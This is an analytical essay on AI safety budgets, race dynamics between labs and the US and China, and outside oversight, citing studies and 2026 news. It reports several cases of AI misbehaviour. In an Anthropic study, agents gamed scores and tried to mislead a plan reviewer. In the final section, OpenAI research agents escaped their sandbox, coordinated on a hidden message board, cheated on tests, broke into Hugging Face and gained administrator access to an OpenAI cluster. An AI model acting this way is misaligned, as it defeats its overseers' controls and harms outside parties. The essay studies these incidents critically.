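Outsiders have already learned important things about models they did not build. WYSO reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, outside researchers helped show that the attack was larger and more severe than the first reports suggested. Independent researchers also discovered further incidents that, they say, OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. Investigators need records of what the agents did, which OpenAI can share with anyone it likes, but they don't need to have trained the agents themselves. Being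 independent of OpenAI may also help them investigate.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

An August 2026 study by two Anthropic researchers and one from Berkeley gives a more exact idea of what alignment research can cost. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting a model to help with something harmful).

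For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. It could then look at the other agents' results and try again. A monitoring program rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers or used the benchmarks' own data, and the researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

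For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked in models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one.

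The contest was not very fair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each human idea had to work the first time, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. In its own summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, against an average of 20% for six human researchers. But comparing averages understates the best human work, because the agents' best method on deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

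The researchers also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had re-run the same method to get a better score by chance, and in eight cases because it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued high scores more aggressively might tamper with the evaluation itself.

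Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for the full 48 hours would have cost $960. Each method trained for about half an hour on a single Nvidia H200 chip, or 75 hours for 150 methods, plus scoring time. The small models were open-weight models from other developers. A university department could afford these costs, and Anthropic has published the code. The powerful model in the main experiment served as the researcher, and anyone could have paid to use it.

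Another experiment did need a frontier developer's help. The researchers gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Outsiders cannot repeat this unless Anthropic gives them the unfinished model. This is good evidence that some safety research needs access to a frontier developer's models, but the experiment would have worked just as well if Anthropic had lent the model to Berkeley.

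The study is also limited to failures researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues expect some harder ones to appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take many long runs instead of half an hour on one chip. Safety research could then need far more computing power than this study used, and the case for large budgets would be stronger than it appears from the $960.

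### The 20% that OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

OpenAI's long-term safety team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen unnamed people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Leike publicly supported part of their account, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. By the time of Kahn's report, Sutskever and Leike had resigned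 and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports the company's explanation that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams.

Nobody seems to have settled what the 20% meant. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the end. Whatever the schedule, OpenAI had tied the promise to the chips it had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 20,600 chips, or about 1.2% of what OpenAI had two years later. (The promise may have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered and not yet received, in which case the share would be higher.)

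The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But a source told Kahn that a shortage of chips had prevented the team's more ambitious work. So computing power matters to safety researchers, but working for a company that has plenty of it does not guarantee them any, because they have to compete for chips with colleagues whose work brings in money.

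### What a bigger budget buys

The best recent figure for safety's share of research computing power is Anthropic's own estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6% of the company's research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026. The estimate covers a single week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September post that introduced such metrics, Anthropic said that outside evaluators working inside the company would monitor them.

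A six per cent share for safety can still be a lot of computing power at a frontier developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If half of that went on research, roughly OpenAI's proportion in 2025, six per cent of the research spending would come to about $300 million that quarter.

The share of staff working on safety is harder to find. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to compliance, safety and similar work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Without the total number of staff, we can't convert these figures into a percentage. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, an outside count from January 2026, used a language model to sort companies'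 publications by their titles. But counting publications can overstate the share of a company's effort that goes to safety if the company keeps its other research secret, and Anthropic generally doesn't publish its work on capabilities.

The share of a lab's budget that goes to safety matters because the rest can fund capabilities. Suppose a lab spends 10% of its budget on safety and the rest on capabilities. If its budget doubles from 100 to 200, it spends an extra 10 on safety and an extra 90 on capabilities. A grant of 10 to an independent safety group would buy the same amount of safety work without the extra 90 for capabilities. At Anthropic's 6%, an extra 100 would put 6 into safety and 94 into everything else.

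The lab would reply that ten units of work on a frontier model may teach more than ten units on whatever model an independent group can download, and that part of the other 90 units pays for the frontier model. The lab also has to keep increasing its spending to stay at the frontier. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year, so a lab that only doubled its budget might soon be studying the dangers of older models.

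This is a serious reply. Suppose a donor has 100 to give, and the lab would spend 10 of it on safety work. The donor could instead spend all 100 on safety work outside the lab, so giving to the lab makes sense only if safety work there is more than ten times as useful, even if the extra capabilities did no harm.

Most of the money does not come from donors, however. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, and few of those investors would otherwise have given it to a safety charity. For investors' money, the fairer comparison is between the doubled budget and the small grant. Let *h* be the harm done by one unit of capability work, measured against the good done by one unit of outside safety work. Doubling the lab's budget is better if:

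10 × *k* − 90 × *h* > 10, which means *h* < (*k* − 1) / 9

If work inside the lab is three times as useful, *h* must be below about 0.22, so a unit of capability work must do less than a quarter as much harm as a unit of outside safety work does good. That depends largely on whether rivals would have made the same advances anyway.

The value of *k* also depends on how much access the lab gives outside researchers. If they had the same access as its own staff, *k* would fall towards 1, and almost any harm from the extra capabilities would make the grant the better choice. Somebody would still have to build the frontier model, but investors will readily pay for that, so a safety donor doesn't need to.

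A lab may not judge these quantities fairly. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core Views*, Matuschak objects that Anthropic never discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom stand to gain if it speeds up. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that a leading company, though it has more influence over other companies' safety practices, "also accelerates the field", but he believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

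### Safety work that lets a model climb higher

In the example, safety work has only benefits. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues that it may also do harm. In the paper's analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so it is kinder to refuse and let her fall now, when she would break only a few bones.

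Applied to AI, the argument has four premises. First, a safety failure is certain to happen at some point. The philosophers define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Third, safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer.

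Some safety work also helps developers build more capable models. Anthropic's *Core Views* acknowledges that people in the field disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is "really" safety research, since it also makes models more valuable. A model that behaves well is easier to sell, and the revenue pays for a stronger one.

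Events in the summer of 2026 also give the argument some support. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it was far below the philosophers' threshold, but it helped persuade Amodei that the industry had to slow down. Better containment might have prevented the attack, and the first such warning might then have involved more capable agents.

A safety measure can increase expected deaths even if later failure isn't certain. Suppose that without the measure, an AI system will fail early and kill 10,000 people. With it, the system will either never fail or fail later and kill 10 million. The measure reduces expected deaths only if the chance of the later failure is below one in a thousand. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become that reliable, because they depend on fallible people and devices, and because precise control is much harder to achieve than damage.

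They concede, more usefully, that a climber can grab handles fixed to the rock as she falls, so although the handles help her go higher, a fall from there may hurt her less. The argument may likewise not apply to safety measures that limit the damage from a failure as well as making one less likely. For example, an AI system that can reach only a few isolated computers will do less harm when it goes wrong, even if it is more powerful than its predecessors.

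The best answer to the climbing analogy is that people can stop AI development. The philosophers assume that the climber will keep going until she falls, yet they leave open the possibility that people will decide not to build very powerful AI. If research shows that a model is dangerous before it fails, and someone acts on it, the research does more than help developers keep going. Anthropic itself hoped that, if safe AI proved impossible, its research would provide the evidence needed to halt development. But whoever receives the evidence must be able and willing to halt it, and a company that has spent billions on building more capable models may not be willing.

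## Rivals: does a careful developer have to be first?

A company that finds its own model dangerous may keep developing it because of the money it has already spent, or because it believes that somebody worse will build the same thing a few months later. Some people who argue this way are worried about a careless company, and others about an authoritarian state, which nearly always means China.

The two fears need different remedies. Congress could require all the leading American companies to take the precautions that a careful developer takes voluntarily, but it can't pass laws that bind the Chinese government.

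Reckless companies can also be competent, which makes careless AI developers more of a worry. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down known flaws in a flight control system, and the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants in very competitive industries.

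How much more careful the company is than its rivals also matters. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. If the most careful company has no plan, its winning the race makes the world safer only if it would notice trouble sooner than its rivals or be more prepared to stop.

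### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. In this model, the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, so a very cautious team that comes second does not reduce it.

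Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability and a team can win by taking risks, but when *µ* is large, the most capable team usually wins.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it's safe, while at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

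Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, neither knows how capable either team is, and both start with a safety level of 0.8. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance rises to about 51%. A win is worth 0.8 to it, because that is roughly the chance that its AI will work, so the team gains about 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams make the cut.

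Both teams keep cutting safety until they would lose as much as they gain by cutting further, at a safety level of 0.5. Half of these races end in disaster, even though both teams wanted a safe AI and acted rationally.

For *n* teams that know nothing about capability, the general result is:

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is larger than 1

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With *µ* at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

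| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. Adding teams usually raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. Making skill more important also lowers the risk. For two bitter enemies who know each other's capability, raising *µ*, the importance of skill, from 1 to 4 cuts the risk from 67% to 23%.

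Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams' knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can maintain. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads the second by 0.3 can maintain a safety level of 0.3. If it took more precautions, the second team would benefit from reducing its own and overtaking it.

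This is the best support in the model for giving one developer vast resources, because a team with a big enough lead can be completely safe without losing the race. But someone who founds a new company to be the careful developer adds a team to the race. If a third team joins the two in the worked example, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

The founders would reply that their company is different from the others. The model rules this out by assuming that all the teams have the same preferences and that each is only as careful as its position allows. But suppose that one of the two teams in the worked example publicly commits itself to total safety and the other believes it. The other team's best choice is then a safety level of about 0.82. That team wins two races out of three, but the overall risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, because a team needs to cut only a few corners when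 its rival cuts none. On these assumptions, a careful developer can greatly reduce the risk of disaster even if it usually loses the race.

If a law forced both teams to choose total safety, the risk would be zero. The original model includes no such law, and nobody in it can inspect a team, fine it or stop it. Because the model describes a race without oversight, it is not evidence that oversight does harm.

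Some of the other assumptions are also doubtful. One is that precautions always slow a team down, although a well-behaved AI model may sell better. Another is that each team chooses its safety level once and can't change it when a rival slows down. A third is that a disaster leaves every team with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this might happen if a disaster led to a complete ban on the technology. After a smaller disaster, the careless company might go bankrupt while its rivals carried on. A team that expected to survive a rival's mistake would have less reason to race.

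### Firms that can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, as real companies can. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as researchers learn more. Once the leading firm's capability passes this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows the further capability exceeds the threshold.

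If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is large, racing at full speed no longer makes sense for either firm, and they can hold each other to a slower pace. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader stops some distance above the threshold and waits. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. Selfish firms could therefore slow down voluntarily, but only if they believe the danger is large.

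Fudenberg and Koh reach almost the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. When a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, so slowing down becomes harder to sustain. The difference comes from timing. A team that learns a rival is close can only take fewer precautions in the older model, while in the newer one it can see that the rival has stopped, and stop too. The newer model is more realistic in this respect because frontier developers make decisions every week, and it implies that companies have a selfish reason to let outsiders report what they have built.

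*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race among three labs with a common limit on the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable. The racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common limit, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. When only one lab slows down, its rivals slow down too, but not as much, and the risk falls by much less than under the common limit.

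The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the model until three labs would choose to race that fast, so the result isn't evidence of how fast real labs race. The model's explanation of why labs race is more convincing than its numbers. Each lab gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the losses from a catastrophe.

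In Gan's model, forcing every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, about four times the share of research computing Anthropic is estimated to devote to it, reduces the risk only from 75% to about 54%. Slowing every lab down reduces the risk far more, because safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability arrives.

### The race to the top

Anthropic tries to change how careless rivals behave, a strategy it calls a race to the top. It aims to show that a responsible practice is possible and to use market pressure to make other companies adopt it. In his November essay, Amodei said that this does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

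The pressure comes partly from recruits. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

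This is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of conversations between his recruits and his competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Another company could then misunderstand why it lost them.

Better evidence comes from September 2026, when Amodei made a demanding promise to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon announced that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, would do the same. OpenAI might have had to offer something similar anyway, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. The practice also seems to be spreading more slowly than the promise did. By November,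 according to Mowshowitz, the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, because they had trade secrets to protect.

Amodei accepts that a leading company also speeds up the field, and he adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, when Anthropic isn't leading. If a company in second place can also raise its rivals' standards, the case for being first depends on whether the extra influence justifies the extra speed. Mowshowitz thinks it doesn't, because Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence while drawing them towards a safety standard he considers woefully inadequate.

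### How far ahead the leaders are

A careful developer that wants to slow down needs to know how far behind its rivals are, and people who talk about a "lead" may mean very different things. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, collects several figures from Fortune's reporting on the United States and China:

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the best models | American companies are "months ahead" | Models that companies have not released |
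| Computing power | The United States has 74% of the world's total | How efficiently each country uses its chips |
| Everyday engineering work | Some Chinese models handle about 75% of the tasks one platform tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models | The hardest tasks, where American models remain better |
| Open models | Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face last year | How capable the models are |

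The downloads show how popular Chinese models are, which matters to a company selling AI but is weak evidence of who will build superintelligence. Performance is more relevant, but "months" could mean three or eleven. The computing figure may best predict the next few years, since developers need chips to train models and to run the AI systems that increasingly do their research.

Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead of other American companies that the others will struggle to catch up. He points to their revenue and benchmark scores, and to OpenAI's work in mathematics. It is hard to work out from this evidence how many months ahead a company is. Released models are also a poor guide to what a company has. According to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, developers seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before selling them. Two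 labs whose products look equally good may therefore be months apart, and neither can be sure which is ahead.

If a lead could be measured exactly, it would be fairly easy to work out how much delay it allows. Suppose a rival needs six months to reach the leader's present level. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up in six months. If the leader works at half speed, the rival catches up in a year, during which the leader does six months' work. In both cases, the leader can fall six months behind its own schedule before it loses its lead.

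The leader gains time if something slows the rival. If chip shortages cut the rival to 80% of its old pace, the leader could work at half speed for 20 months and end up ten months behind schedule.

A lead of several months leaves ample room for a six-week delay like the one Anthropic has accepted, but probably not for the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. To get that time, he needs his American rivals to slow down as well, and either a larger lead over China or an agreement with it.

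These calculations may overstate the danger of slowing down. They assume that a rival would keep its pace after the leader stops. But following is easier than leading, and a rival that has been learning from the leader's models would have less to copy, so it might catch up without being about to overtake. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself.

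### The argument from China

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down, but only by as much time as their companies are ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as arguing that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI and, even if they kept control, could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarizes a June essay in which he compared a nation with AI fighting one without it to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He wanted a coalition of democracies to share supply chains and keep advanced chips from their adversaries.

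The comparison with swordsmen would fit if China had no AI, but its models are only months behind. A lead that short could decide a war only if it grew very quickly, which might happen through recursive self-improvement. The argument for staying ahead of China is therefore strongest if AI can rapidly improve itself, but that would also make the technology most dangerous to the country that builds it first.

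Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. A country might have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers that a drone army needs. A lead in one kind of cyberattack that the other side couldn't detect would matter a great deal, while a few points on a benchmark might not matter at all.

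He also accuses Amodei of a contradiction. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes it will obey the state that built it. This is a little unfair, because Amodei mentions both possibilities. But the two possibilities call for different policies. If the main danger is that nobody can control the AI, China's leaders have as much to fear from it as anyone else and might agree to slow down, whereas if they can control it, they have much more to gain by winning the race.

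Fear of a Chinese lead may also make China more dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A Chinese minister could say the same about the US, and each would give the other a reason to continue. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The accusation is understandable, because Amodei had proposed cooperation with China and tighter controls on its chips in the same essay.

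That doesn't make the controls a mistake. Fist and Khan also want to extend the American lead to gain time. But the United States can extend its lead either by slowing China or by speeding itself up, and only slowing China gives American safety researchers more time.

### A slowdown that binds everyone

Many employees of AI companies have asked for a way out of the race. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" when it appeared in late July 2026, and the number later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for a pause, since each company and country was under pressure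 not to slow down alone.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that they disagreed about what should happen next. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, preferred that the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. The letter is therefore good evidence that people at rival labs feel trapped in a race, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular rule.

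Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further on 6 September in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading the reasoning that a model writes out while it works, which is one of its main ways to detect bad intentions. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until there were shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

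He also argued that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems, stop rogue agents and invent protection against other threats, such as engineered pathogens. This is a better argument for being first than a general appeal to good intentions, because a defender who finds a security flaw before an attacker can fix it. The argument is weaker for pathogens, since people can't patch their bodies as they patch software. It also justifies building a defensive model only if the developer can keep that model under control, which Pachocki says no lab has fully learned to do.

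Pachocki wrote that OpenAI concentrates its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he also said that researchers should not collectively choose a great acceleration. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still go as fast as it can until they do, but it can also claim to want this without meaning it. If OpenAI is racing only because its competitors are, it should welcome a well-designed rule that binds them all, but Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

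Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. A promise to stop would then be worthless unless somebody could punish a company for breaking it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) is slightly more hopeful. When the danger is great compared with the profit from continuing, each of two firms would prefer to stop if the other did too. They would still need good information about each other and enough trust. With too little trust, they race until the disaster happens.

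Better monitoring does not always help. Clark (2026) explains in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, that a firm may be tempted to wait for its rival to stop first if it can quickly find out whether the rival has done so. At intermediate levels of trust, a little more transparency can therefore prevent an early stop, although very fast detection makes stopping safe again. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that companies will have to share information about their work and let others verify it.

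### Verifying a pact with China

American companies could slow down together if Congress made them, or gave them relief from the antitrust laws that may stop them from agreeing to do so. The usual reply is that a pact with China would be worthless because nobody could verify it. The employees' letter partly supports this, since its signatories said that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier.

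The difficulty of verification would depend on what the two countries promise. A large data centre is difficult to hide because it needs so much electricity and so many chips. A limit like Gan's on the share of computing power that goes into research would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to go inside the data centres, and each government would worry that the inspectors were spies.

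Amodei thinks some agreements could work. As Kumari reports, he believes they need either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. The two countries might begin by banning certain dangerous uses of AI, then test models for acute risks and set up a global standards body. A limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would be more ambitious. He expects a broad limit on the pace of AI to be much harder to agree on, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

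Some researchers would rely on threats instead. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals in which the United States and China keep to a slowdown because each could sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. This requires less trust, but each country would still need to detect cheating, and a false alarm could start the conflict that the pact was meant to prevent.

Even if no agreement with China is possible, competition with China limits only how long American companies can safely delay. It is not a reason to reject oversight that causes no delay, or for a careless American company to skip precautions that would take a week when the United States is months ahead.

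## Outside oversight: is it too slow, too uninformed or too risky?

Even a developer with no rivals might object to outside control by arguing that the overseers would do the job badly. Critics of regulation complain that officials are too slow and know too little about AI, that inspectors could leak dangerous secrets, and that laws written early will require the wrong precautions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company and of the Australian government. How outsiders and OpenAI handled these break-ins is better evidence about these complaints than anyone had a year earlier.

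### Slow to start or slow to decide

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, while Congress can take several years to act on anything.

Amodei concludes from this that governments should start sooner and act faster, with binding rules on testing. Somebody else could accept the same point and conclude that governments should stay out of the way, because any law will be out of date before it takes effect. Which conclusion the complaint supports depends on who is slow. While a legislature takes years to pass a law, the developer can do as it likes and the public bears the risk, whereas an agency that takes months to approve a model delays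 the developer. Only the agency's slowness gives a careful developer a reason to ask for latitude.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, had the second kind in mind when he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026), referring to the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. But no American agency has to approve a model before its release, so for now this is a danger that developers haven't experienced.

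The first kind of slowness has a long history. L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*, an opinion column, gives several examples, including black lung, a disease of coal miners. Doctors identified it in the mid-19th century, but the federal government did not start overseeing coal dust until 1969. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission five years after the 1929 crash. The columnist favours regulation and chose cases that support his view, but they show that a government can be very slow to regulate an industry without burdening it.

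Amodei himself complains that oversight is too slow in medicine. A typical drug candidate takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system, and he expects AI to overwhelm that system with new drugs. He wants agencies to prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. He worries more about delay than about missed dangers when regulators review the products of AI, but the reverse when they oversee AI itself.

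### Drug reviewers with a deadline

An obvious remedy for a slow agency is a deadline. Congress tried this in 1992, when it let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies in return for a commitment to decide on most applications within a fixed time. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, studied what happened next. Approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines, and the drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline turned out worse than drugs it approved at other times:

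| Later problem | Odds compared with drugs approved at other times |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high |
| A new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times as high |
| The manufacturer stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high |

If companies normally withdrew 2 drugs in every 100, odds 5.5 times as high would raise that to about 10 in every 100.

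Withdrawals are rare, though, so the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be small or enormous. FDA staff disputed the finding in a letter to the same journal, saying they could not reproduce it with the agency's own data. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, even if nobody rushes. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems in a further analysis.

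If Carpenter is right, a law that gave officials 30 days to review an AI model might make reviews faster but less careful. An agency with more reviewers could meet the same deadline with less risk, so the risk of quick oversight depends partly on funding.

A drug that stays in the laboratory doesn't endanger the public, so it makes sense to concentrate drug review just before sale. But an AI model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Both of the summer's break-ins involved models that OpenAI had not released, so approval before release, however fast, would have come too late to prevent either. Drug reviewers also have results from trials that count what happened to patients, and nobody has a comparable test for loss of control. However, much AI testing happens on computers and need not take years.

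### The attack on Hugging Face

Amodei also presents the second complaint, that outside overseers are too uninformed, although he does not think it decisive. He credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with the point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, so their rules are both burdensome and ineffective. A government can hire people who understand AI, but they will not know what happened inside a company unless someone tells them or lets them look.

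In July, OpenAI did not know either. In May and June it had begun training several research models it did not intend to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some found ways to get online and leave one another messages on a makeshift message board. When OpenAI then tested them on a set of hacking problems, some of which may have had no solution, agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found one another again, shared what they learned, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, obtaining passwords and a limited amount of private data.

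Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, with help from AI that sorts its security alerts. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described the attacker as a system of autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know whose model the agents ran on.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned of its own part in the breach only about a week after it happened. By the time a security alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

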